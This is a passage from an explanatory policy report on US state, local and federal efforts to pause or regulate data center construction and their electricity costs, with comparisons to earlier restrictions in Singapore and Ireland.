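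The legislature's bill is still pending. It was on its way to Governor Hochul in early December, when supporters rallied to urge her to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she has until the end of the year to decide. Because the legislature has adjourned, the bill will also fail if she leaves it unsigned for 30 days, as Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026) explains. The order would remain in force without the bill. But a developer who shrinks a project to 45 MW to avoid the order could still be covered later, because a compromise could bring back the 20 MW threshold.

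| | Three-year bill | One-year bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in early December 2026 | Gave way to the one-year bill | Passed June 4, awaiting the governor's decision | In force since July 14 |
| Size covered | 20 MW or more | 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more |
| Approvals halted | State and local permits | State environmental approvals | Discretionary state environmental permits |
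| End of the halt | 90 days after new regulations, at least three years away | One year after the law takes effect | Completion of the impact study, with no deadline |
| Projects under way | Covers pending applications | Exempts projects already under construction | Exempts applications complete before July 14 |

### Maine, Texas and other states

Maine nearly acted before New York. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have halted large data center projects for 18 months, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, less than three months before Hochul's order. Mills and Hochul are both Democrats, and in both states the legislature was more willing than the governor to stop construction. A governor who wants to keep control of a pause can issue a narrower one by order, as Hochul did, and an order is easier to withdraw than a law.

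Texas matters more to the industry than either state. It has roughly a quarter of the US data center capacity due to open by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate reported by Reuters and cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In 2025, before the backlash peaked, Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6, which covers new electricity users of 75 MW or more. They must tell the utility whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, and the grid operator can make them cut their demand in an emergency. The law regulates how a data center connects to the grid but lets the developer choose the site.

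In August 2026, Abbott went further and paused grid approvals for new data centers. Gina Hinojosa, now the governor-elect, wants an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In November, a majority of the Texas Senate signed on to another data center bill, SB 338, as joint authors.

Georgia also elected a Democratic governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had campaigned partly on a moratorium. Long and Webb report that Republican Representative Nancy Mace backs a pause in her state, South Carolina, though most Republicans in Congress prefer that companies voluntarily promise to pay for their own power.

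Illinois is trying to regulate data centers without halting them, and its experience suggests that such rules can be harder to pass than a halt. The POWER Act, a 638-page bill, would set requirements for data centers' use of water and energy and make them disclose more to their host communities. It failed in the spring and again in the autumn session. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) describes environmental groups, the data center industry and organized labor as still at odds. Asked which issues remained, the House sponsor, Robyn Gabel, answered "everything." The three sides disagree over water use, payments to host communities, how far a data center should cut its demand when the grid is short of power, and when it may run its diesel generators.

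The Senate sponsor, Ram Villivalam, then filed a 48-page alternative. It focuses on annual payments that developers would negotiate with each host community, and would have state agencies study energy and water use and propose laws later. Environmental advocates called it "skinny" because it leaves out most of the provisions they care about. The negotiators hoped to have a new text by December 18, in time for a vote before the new legislature takes office.

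A moratorium bill mainly has to specify which projects to stop and for how long. The POWER Act has to specify how much water every future data center may use and when it may run a generator, and each of those choices costs somebody money. New York's legislature took only days to pass a bill that combined permanent rules with a halt, so a bill's length alone doesn't explain the difference. But the governor hasn't signed that bill.

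Arizona had approved 107 applications for its data center tax break before it froze the program. A freeze on new applications does not by itself affect projects that have already qualified, so a state that acts after a boom may save much less than its lawmakers expect.

### Towns and counties

Local governments have acted more often than states. According to Long and Webb, dozens of municipalities, in both Republican and Democratic areas, had passed moratoria before New York's order. In July, a Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium. Any exact count would be less reliable than "dozens", because no comprehensive public register exists and most of these decisions get little attention outside the area.

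The votes of November 3 are much better documented. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in 10 states, 40 of which went in favor of new limits or requirements. Ohio alone had 21. Other trackers' totals range from just under 40 to 45, partly because some published before all the results were in. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports that by November 4 the election site Ballotpedia had found at least 50 measures for all of 2026, and that 46 of the 47 already decided had gone in favor of limits.

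Some reports exaggerated what voters had approved. The text of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) contradicts its headline, mentioning at least six localities that voted for an outright ban. Two of them, the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, passed their bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

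Other measures were milder. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, usually 25 MW, which would allow a modest business data center but block almost any campus for training AI models. Some measures imposed a temporary halt, such as 180 days, while others required a public vote before officials could approve a project. A few were only advisory, so officials can ignore them. One Kansas community imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

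That last provision could matter a good deal, because a council can repeal its own moratorium at its next meeting if a developer makes a better offer, but it may have no power to repeal a measure that voters passed. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives. Where state law allows initiatives, residents who distrust their council can use one to bypass it.

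The results are a poor guide to how the average town would vote, because the places with a measure on the ballot had organized opponents and often a project to oppose. In those places, 77% of voters rejected data center development. A statewide poll by Ohio Northern University in October found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed construction in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and caps on very large sites, according to Fox 2 Detroit. Those majorities are much smaller than the ones in Urbana or Hubbard. The one measure that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would only have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

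The industry lost despite outspending its opponents. The activist group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies spent about 100 times as much as local campaigns. The group has an obvious interest in a high estimate, but the results would be striking even if the industry's advantage were much smaller.

A local vote usually can't undo a project that already has its approvals. Under a doctrine called vested rights, an owner who has obtained a permit, and in some states has also started building in reliance on it, can finish under the old rules. The exact requirements vary by state. National Law Review advises developers to check whether their approvals are final and to address the risk of new local limits in their contracts. A company that expects a ballot measure therefore has a reason to hurry, so a campaign for a moratorium may speed up some applications.

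More votes were due in December. The New Republic lists one in Arkansas on December 1 and another in North Dakota on December 15.

### The case against a pause

Construction unions make the most concrete objection. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, said that his members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers, according to News From The States. He opposed only the bill's 12-month halt on new data centers, not its permanent rules. The state's Building and Construction Trades Council also wanted oversight that would not stop development, according to its memo in Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Send Hochul One-Year Ban on New Data Centers*.

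Senator Gonzalez replied that data centers create few jobs for their cost. That is a good argument against subsidizing them, but a less convincing defense of the pause, because construction workers need the next project however few jobs it creates per dollar. If developers wait out the pause, most of the jobs will start a year late, and if they build in another state instead, New York's workers will lose those jobs altogether.

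Business groups object to the permanent rules as well. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State called the one-year bill's mandates "expansive and unworkable". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *State Bill of Shame* (2026) argues that the earlier three-year bill would have killed any proposal to build a data center in New York and put the state at a competitive disadvantage. That prediction is plausible for a halt of more than three years with no final date, since few investors would hold land and financing for so long. It is much less plausible for a one-year halt. Gonzalez defends the permanent rules by saying that companies should pay their fair share of the costs, which is hard to dispute in principle. But a utility commission could impose a cost rule without stopping any permits, so the need for one doesn't by itself justify a pause.

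The better argument for a pause is that it gives New York time to decide who will pay for new equipment before committing to it. With 12 GW waiting to connect, the state could otherwise commit to a lot of equipment first. The legislature's bill partly wastes that time because its report is due six months after permits resume. Hochul's order avoids this problem by tying the end of the pause to the study, but it leaves developers without an end date.

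Opponents also complained that the New York bill would prevent municipalities from making their own decisions. They have a point. Although neither the bill nor the order applies to local permits, a town that wants a data center for its tax revenue cannot have one if the project also needs a state permit that the state won't issue. Supporters can answer that water and power systems cross town boundaries, so one town's approval can burden its neighbors. The governor's order does offer willing towns some help, because it directed the state's development agency to write guidance for negotiating local investment and hiring with developers.

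In Washington, the usual objection to a national moratorium is that it would help China. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told Long and Webb that a blanket moratorium would hand AI over to China. Senator Bernie Sanders replied that the country needs to slow down to understand what AI will do to the economy, privacy and children's mental health. Gottheimer's objection has less force against a pause in one state, because a company can often build in another, and Free Press Journal cites analysts who expect some projects to move.

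The industry's lobbyists worry about that option disappearing. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said companies feared the precedent more than the loss of New York, because developers now have to assume a pause could happen anywhere. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, wanted the industry to "wake up quick" and start solving the problem.

New local limits threaten companies that already own data centers less than those that want to build them. National Law Review reports early market commentary that operating and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable as the limits slow the construction of additional capacity. Their owners face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

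## What is the US federal government trying to do about data centers?

Federal policy on data centers mostly concerns who pays for their electricity. The Trump administration wants companies to build more data centers, and only a few members of Congress have proposed a halt. But both parties want to tell voters that data centers, not households, will pay for the new power lines and plants.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

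The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, by 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. The bill would use a 1978 law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, to require state regulators to consider a standard for electric utilities written by Congress. Under that standard, data centers above 100 MW would pay the full incremental cost of the grid upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Incremental cost is what the utility spends only because the data center connected. State regulators could reject the standard after considering it, and a state with a comparable policy could qualify for an exemption, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

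The bill originally could have applied to any project with peak demand of 100 MW or more, which might have included a large factory. A House committee narrowed it to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Technology companies had argued that regulators should treat them like other large power users, although Google and Microsoft backed the bill.

Senators blocked the bill twice, once through a single senator's objection and once in a 57 to 43 vote. On September 17, Republican Senator Jon Husted of Ohio asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, objected, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. He asked the Senate to pass his own bill instead, and Ohio's other senator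 objected.

Republicans then forced a vote on September 30 on advancing the House bill. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that four Democrats joined the Republicans, for 57 votes in favor. The measure failed because the Senate generally needs 60 votes to move a disputed bill forward.

Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer objected that the bill was "totally optional" and that no company would have to comply. He was right that it imposed no duty on data centers. States that already had a comparable rule might have been exempt, and the states least willing to adopt one could have refused. The bill might still have had an effect, because consumer advocates could have used the required review to press a reluctant commission. But the timing supports Schumer's suspicion that Republicans wanted a campaign issue, since the vote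 came five weeks before the midterms and Husted was in a close race in which his past support for data centers had become a liability.

Heinrich's alternative, the GRID Savings Act, would direct FERC, the federal energy regulator, to write rules making electricity customers of 150 MW or more pay for certain grid upgrades, according to a summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. It is binding but narrower than the House bill. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* notes that it covers only transmission, while the House bill also covers power plants and local distribution. A 120 MW data center would fall under the House standard but not Heinrich's rule. His bill would also reopen the dispute over which powers belong to FERC and which to the states.

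Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Paul Tonko's Power for the People Act would also use the wait for a grid connection as leverage. It would have FERC require grid operators to create a separate queue for data centers. According to the *Power for the People Fact Sheet* from Tonko's office, projects that bring their own new generation and batteries, limit pollution and create good jobs would get priority. Developers care a great deal about speed, so a better place in the queue might persuade them to do things that Congress would struggle to require.

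### Faster permits in exchange for cost rules

Two months later, Heinrich got a broader cost law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which he wrote with Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse and Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. It became law on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

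The law speeds up federal approvals for energy and infrastructure projects and makes data centers pay more of the cost of their electricity. Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* lists the main changes to permits. Federal agencies must usually decide on a permit within 120 days of finishing an environmental review. Opponents have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits against an approval. Agencies also lose most of their power to revoke a permit already in effect, except in cases such as fraud, a violation of law or an immediate threat to health or safety.

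Most of these changes help data centers indirectly, by making it easier to build the gas plants, pipelines and power lines that supply them. According to Legal 500, whether a data center gets built still depends first on community support and on state and local zoning and permits. A town that has banned data centers can therefore keep its ban.

Legal 500 describes two main parts of the cost rules, based on the text the sponsors released on September 30. The sponsors amended the bill in November, so some details may differ in the law.

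The first part concerns **transmission prices**. FERC would have to ensure that a data center pays its share of the existing grid's cost and the cost of any new equipment built for it. Suppose a utility's transmission system costs $100 million a year, and a new data center will account for a tenth of its use and need a new line costing $5 million a year. The data center would pay $10 million for the existing system and $5 million for the line. The utility's other customers would pay $90 million, $10 million less than before. The utility could not also charge them for the new line.

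The second part would set a minimum charge, which the bill calls a **ratepayer protection floor**, for data centers of 20 MW or more. The minimum covers everything the utility spends because the data center connected, including power plants, storage and local distribution. The utility could not pass any of these costs on to other customers, even if the data center canceled its contract early, and would have to obtain financial guarantees before it started building. States could charge data centers more than the minimum and use the extra money to lower other people's rates. They could also make a data center supply its own generation or accept limits on when it draws power.

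The floor would apply only to data centers that connect after the law takes effect. A separate clause, "Protection of American Industry", would let states give data centers worse rates and lower priority for service than factories. Legal 500 points out that this clause isn't limited to new data centers, so a state could try to use it against ones already running.

These provisions are much stronger than the House bill's requirement to consider a standard. However, the transmission part depends on a final rule from FERC. The September text gave the agency about two and a half years to issue that rule, though the November amendments may have changed the deadline.

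### Who opposed the law, and why

Most Democrats in both chambers voted against the bill, though Schumer supported it. Fourteen Senate Democrats, one independent senator and 46 House Democrats joined most Republicans in voting for it, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026).

Environmental groups objected mainly to the permit changes. Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that only about a quarter of the bill consisted of provisions both sides liked, on transmission and data center costs, and that the rest rewrote environmental laws more than 55 years old. WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that critics also expected the bill to give tribes and the public less say over projects. The National Congress of American Indians and 10 other Indigenous groups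 warned that the bill put sacred sites at risk, though not all tribes agreed.

The dispute over climate change is about which projects companies will build. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists told WBJB that each side was betting that easier building would favor its own kind of energy. In WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026), Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon argues that the bill would bring a flood of natural gas for data centers while still allowing Trump to obstruct transmission for renewable energy.

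Supporters could cite the research firm Rhodium Group, which found that the reforms could reduce emissions from powering data centers by 31% to 90%, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The reduction would come from powering data centers from a cleaner grid instead of their own gas plants. But Elizabeth Bast of Oil Change International claims that even in the bill's best case, US emissions in 2040 would miss a modest climate goal by more than 2.1 billion tons, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). Both claims could be true, because Rhodium's covers only data centers while Bast's covers the whole economy. Still, Rhodium's range is so wide that the benefit clearly depends on which power sources get built, which is what Merkley has doubts about.

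Some Democrats wanted to wait until January, when their party would control both chambers and could ask for more. The environmentalist Bill McKibben said it would be "highly ironic" if Congress made data centers easier to build after an election shaped by opposition to them. Whitehouse replied that Democrats had run on making data centers accountable and would be "silly not to take this win."

I find Whitehouse's case stronger on costs than on permits. A new Congress could have written tougher cost rules, but it would have had to get them past the same president, and data centers would have kept connecting in the meantime. The permit changes will be hard for a later administration to undo, because the law protects permits that are already in effect.

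Public anger over data centers may have helped the bill pass. On November 9, less than four weeks before the bill became law, The Standard reported that the investment firm TD Cowen had cut its estimate of the bill's chances from 40% before the election to 25%. Joseph Majkut of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the provisions on data center costs "might save the bill."

### Bills for a halt and for reporting

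Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders (S. 4214) and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (H.R. 9442) would stop data center construction before setting rules for it. Food & Water Watch, which campaigned against fracking in New York, worked closely with both of them on the legislation, according to E&E News. Some Republicans also like the idea of a halt, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who has called for a moratorium.

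New York's pause ends when a state agency finishes a study. The Sanders halt would end only after both chambers and the president had agreed on several contentious AI laws, so it could last for years even if most members of Congress wanted it over. The industry would have a strong reason to support those laws so it could start building again. But anyone who wanted the halt to continue would have a reason to block them, even if they agreed with them. The bill's export restriction wouldn't remove that problem, because it doesn't affect construction in the United States.

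Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has written a less drastic proposal, the *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Discussion Draft*. It would require certificates for data centers and fund air and water pollution monitoring and noise reduction. The certificate requirement could become a significant federal rule on where data centers can be built if companies could not build without one.

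Markey also sponsors the Senate version of the main reporting bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the House version, H.R. 9183, on June 8. The bill would cover any facility, or connected group of facilities, that is above 50 MW and houses equipment for training or running AI. Operators would report the full range of their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year, and the agency would publish the reports after removing confidential commercial information.

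If an operator failed to report, the EPA would first seek corrective action. Once the report was six months late, the agency could impose a penalty based on the size of the facility and the length of the delay. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill sets no dollar amount and authorizes no extra money for the agency. A small fine would do little to deter a company running a billion-dollar campus, and the EPA would have to find staff to check the reports. Still, the bill is considerably stricter than a 2024 version that would have made reporting voluntary.

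H.R. 9183 would not systematically reveal how many chips an operator has or which AI models it trains. It does not preempt state law, so a state could require more disclosure. BAAJA may already have created a narrower federal duty, since the September text included a section requiring data centers to report on their electricity demand.

The main federal measures cover data centers of very different sizes:

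| Measure | Data centers covered | Main effect | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAJA | 20 MW or more for the ratepayer floor; no minimum for transmission prices (September text) | Faster federal permits; data centers pay more of their power costs | Signed December 3 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Above 100 MW | States must consider a cost rule | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
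| GRID Savings Act | 150 MW or more | FERC writes a cost rule for transmission | Blocked in the Senate on September 17 |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Above 50 MW | Annual reports to the EPA | Pending in Congress |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bills | AI sites above 20 MW | Construction stops until Congress passes AI laws | Pending in Congress |

### The White House: a pledge, federal land and state AI laws

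Before BAAJA, the administration's main response to worries about electricity bills was the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The Senate energy committee's summary of Heinrich's bill calls the pledge "just a promise" that doesn't specify how companies will pay. Latitude Media describes the special terms that utilities have begun to set for data centers as essentially binding versions of the pledge. The pledge may still help people who want binding rules, because a company that has publicly promised to cover its full costs will find it awkward to argue that a law requiring the same thing is unfair.

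The administration also wants data centers on federal land. Representative Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, opposed BAAJA partly because she thought it "greenlights" that agenda, and KUNC reports that the law will speed up approvals for such projects. Local zoning generally doesn't apply on federal land, so even if a county banned data centers above 25 MW, a company could lease federal land there and build a 500 MW campus, although it would need power, water and roads from outside the site. The government could attach strict conditions to the lease, but this administration has shown more interest in approving projects quickly.

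So far, the best-known federal attempts to override state or local rules have targeted state AI laws, not county bans on data centers on private land. In 2025, a Republican budget bill would have effectively prevented states from enforcing many AI regulations for 10 years, and senators made federal money for internet infrastructure depend on compliance. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision (Duffy, 2025, *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*). Opponents objected that it would shield technology companies when there was no comprehensive federal AI law to replace the state ones.

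A newer proposal, the FRONTIER Act, concerns state rules on the most advanced AI models. Its Republican co-author, Representative Jay Obernolte, wants to prevent a patchwork of such rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been revising the bill so that it would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

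Laws like these would probably leave most data center rules alone. Electricity rates and limits on a building's height, noise or electrical demand apply whatever its computers do. The risk is greater for a state law that regulates both data centers and AI, such as one that requires owners to submit their AI models for testing before they can get a building permit. A court could treat that condition as AI regulation and strike it down. Advocates who want both kinds of rule might do better to put them in separate bills.

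Federal law is more likely to displace state decisions about the grid. BAAJA expands FERC's power to approve certain interstate transmission lines when state permitting stalls. A state could keep control over a data center but be overruled on the line that supplies it. But the September text expressly preserves state authority over retail electricity service.

### FERC's rules for large power users

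FERC had been working on data centers for two years before Congress gave it new instructions. The dispute began with co-location, in which a data center sits beside a power plant and takes electricity directly from it. Developers like co-location because connecting to the grid can take more than five years in some regions. Other customers worry that the data center will rely on the grid for backup without paying its share of the grid's costs.

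In November 2024, FERC rejected an arrangement at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that would have raised the power supply to an adjacent Amazon campus from 300 to 480 MW. Opponents argued that it could shift as much as $140 million a year in costs to other customers, according to Mondaq's *From Rejection To National Rulemaking*. FERC ruled on the narrower ground that PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., had not shown why this project needed special terms.

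FERC then reviewed PJM's general rules and found them unreasonable in December 2025. It ordered PJM to offer three new kinds of service, described in Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*. The first gives a co-located data center whatever power the grid can spare until the upgrades the data center needs are complete. The second guarantees a fixed amount and forbids the data center to take more. For instance, a 500 MW campus that contracts for 100 MW must get the other 400 MW from its own plant or reduce its use. The third also sets a contracted amount but doesn't guarantee that the grid will supply it. All co-located data centers must also pay for some services that keep the grid stable, even when they draw no power from it.

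In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC for a rulemaking to set policy for every transmission provider under its authority. FERC instead went region by region, through its June 2026 orders to the grid operators. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that this kept the operators on a "short leash" but was less than the administration wanted.

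The operators have since filed their answers. If FERC finds that they have failed to address its concerns, it can write the rules itself. Commissioner David LaCerte called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Setting rules region by region makes some sense because the grids differ, but a developer could face several sets of terms. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would direct FERC to issue a single final rule on connecting large users.

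Howland (2026) reported in July, in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, that ratepayer advocates from five states had complained that the June order to PJM did not address who should pay for network upgrades. BAAJA now requires FERC to address this question. FERC will have to decide at roughly the same time how data centers connect and what they pay, and a generous decision on one could undo a strict decision on the other. For example, if FERC counts a data center as a light user of the grid because it has its own power plant, the data center will pay a smaller share of the existing grid's costs.

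### The Congress that takes office in January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, they will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Bills that have not become law by early January, including the Ratepayer Protection Act and the Sanders moratorium, will expire with the old Congress, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

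Several Democrats who will shape the new bills have already taken positions. Heinrich and Whitehouse are the top Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees, which normally puts them in line to become chairs. They wrote BAAJA, so both have a reason to defend it. Whitehouse has promised "rigorous oversight" of how the administration carries it out, according to CBS News. Jared Huffman, the top Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called the law the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. He will probably be less patient with it than the two senators, particularly where it makes building on public land easier.

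On the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Barragán voted for the Ratepayer Protection Act but called it "a first step." She wants Congress to address health, pollution and labor standards too. Other Democrats on the committee have raised water use, noise and secrecy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*. Because BAAJA's cost rules are in place, these are now the more obvious subjects for a new bill.

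Congressional committees can also investigate data centers by issuing subpoenas, which don't require 60 votes in the Senate or the president's signature. A subpoena could force a company to disclose its electricity contracts or its dealings with local officials. Markey has suggested, jokingly, that Congress will issue a huge number of subpoenas. But committees will have to divide their attention between data centers, AI companies' safety incidents and the dispute over chip exports to China.

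Democrats have not agreed on who will lead the work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee, but on December 1 he lost the contest for party leader to Schumer, who has not taken a position.

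The choice of committee could determine what kind of bill emerges. The House sent even the modest reporting bill to two committees, Science as well as Energy and Commerce. A bill that combined electricity rates, public land and the safety of AI models would go to more committees, and any of their chairs could delay it or demand changes. A select committee could consider those subjects together, but House leaders would have to decide whether it could write legislation or only hold hearings. If the existing committees keep control, members will find it easier to pass separate bills on electricity and pollution than one that also regulates what the computers do.

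## What happened where other countries restricted data centers earlier?

Most American rules on data centers date from 2025 or 2026, so it is too early to tell how long they will last. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019, and Ireland's regulator began restricting their grid connections in 2021. Both have since replaced the original halt, but neither lets developers build as freely as they did before. The European Union started with a reporting requirement and is still deciding what standards data centers should meet.

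### Singapore's pause

In 2019, Singapore's government told the industry that it was pausing the growth of data centers while it reviewed its policy. The Economic Development Board, a state agency that attracts investment, explains that data centers use a lot of land, water and energy, and that their growth had to fit the country's climate commitments. Its account doesn't mention an earlier public warning or a new law. Companies could still finish some existing projects and expansions, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres*.

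On March 4, 2022, a senior minister of state announced that the government intended to lift the moratorium (Rajah & Tann Asia, *Building Green Data Centres*, 2022). Applications opened that July. In July 2023, EDB (2023) announced that four operators would share about 80 MW of new capacity. Accounts differ on whether the moratorium lasted three or four years, probably because a year passed between the call for applications and the awards.

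Singapore had replaced its ban with a quota. It invited companies to compete for a small amount of capacity and favored those with the most efficient designs, the best international connections and the largest benefits to the economy. A second round opened on December 1, 2025, with at least 200 MW on offer, according to IMDA's *Call for Application* (2025), a notice from the agency that runs the competition with the EDB. Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* reports that the round ran through March 2026. If the second round releases only its minimum, the two rounds will add up to about 280 MW of new capacity since 2019, while Meta's Louisiana campus could use almost 18 times that amount.

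A government can demand more from developers under a quota than through ordinary permit conditions. If a rule applies to every project, officials have to set it at a level most developers can meet or accept that most projects will fail. When developers compete for 80 MW, officials need only a few who are willing to build to a very high standard. But this depends on developers wanting to build in that particular place, and many American counties don't have that advantage.

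### Did the pause push data centers into neighboring countries?

Data centers multiplied elsewhere in Southeast Asia during and after Singapore's pause. Purser argues in Asterisk that the regional expansion "continued regardless" and notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have together committed billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser expects an American moratorium to move construction elsewhere too.

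Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, is the most likely case of a direct effect. In 2020, a company that wanted a new site near its Singapore customers couldn't get one in the city, and Johor was the obvious alternative. But companies had other reasons to go there. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* attributes their interest in places such as Johor to Singapore's scarce land, strict planning controls and environmental regulations. Singapore was also the second most expensive place in the world to build data centers in 2025, at $14.53 per watt. At that price, the 80 MW awarded in 2023 would cost nearly $1.2 billion to build.

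The pause probably sped up Johor's growth, but it only coincided with most of the expansion farther away. Companies were also planning large data centers in the Gulf states, which are much too far away to substitute for a site in Singapore. Purser doesn't identify any project that moved because of the pause, and a regional total doesn't separate projects that moved from ones that companies would have built anyway.

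Comparing the years before and after 2022 wouldn't settle the matter either. Singapore still offered very little capacity after it lifted the pause, while demand for AI computing rose sharply worldwide. If Johor kept growing quickly after 2022, that could reflect the quota, the AI boom or Johor's lower costs.

### Ireland's warnings and the halt around Dublin

Ireland restricted data centers because its grid was short of capacity, a problem that EirGrid, the national transmission operator, had described years earlier. In August 2018, EirGrid sent its data center customers a paper warning that it might have to offer connections around Dublin beyond what the local network could carry. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2019) adds that the region's power needs were expected to rise by about 38% between 2017 and 2025. The previous increase of that size had taken 50 years,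 from 1930 to 1980.

EirGrid's first response was mild. In June 2019, it began requiring companies to have planning permission before they could receive a final connection offer, which stopped speculative projects from reserving capacity. Where the grid was crowded, it offered connections to data centers that could adjust when they used power. EirGrid still intended to connect the new customers and described its task as making the most of a new industry.

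By 2021, the problem had spread from Dublin's power lines to the national supply of electricity. Mondaq's *Security of supply and data centre connections* (2021) reports that when the Irish regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), consulted on new rules that summer, it cited recent outages and planned power plants that had never been built. EirGrid issued seven "amber alerts", which warn of problems with the energy supply, in 12 months.

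The consultation closed on July 7, and the regulator issued its direction on November 23. Under the direction, grid operators could offer a data center a connection only if the connection was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The data center also needed enough on-site generation or battery storage to meet its own demand.

The regulator said a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* calls the result a "de facto" moratorium because the criteria were so hard to meet. Just before Christmas 2021, EirGrid began telling operators that it would not connect new data centers in the Dublin area until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*.

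The state's investment agency was a powerful ally of the industry. Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes* reports that EirGrid agreed to assess Dublin applications case by case after the agency's head, Martin Shanahan, personally contacted EirGrid's chief executive. But RTÉ's *No new data centres for the capital for the foreseeable future* reports that EirGrid confirmed it would consider new applications only for other parts of the country.

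Whatever EirGrid promised, it stopped offering connections to new data centers, even outside Dublin. It had signed 16 connection agreements for data centers between 2010 and 2021. In February 2023, an official answer in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2023), confirmed that no new data center had been offered a connection since the November 2021 direction.

### Why electricity use kept rising

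Ireland's data centers used almost twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office, or CSO:

| Year | Data centers' electricity use (gigawatt-hours) | Share of national metered use |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% |
| 2018, year of EirGrid's warning | 2,182 | 8% |
| 2021, year of the regulator's direction | 4,012 | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% |

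Data centers accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in the country's metered electricity use between 2021 and 2025. The direction didn't prevent this because it applied to new connections, and companies had already contracted for much more power than they were using. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts the contracted total at 2 GW. Consumption averaged about 0.9 GW in 2025, so existing customers could roughly double their use without any new connections, though data centers seldom draw their full contracted amount.

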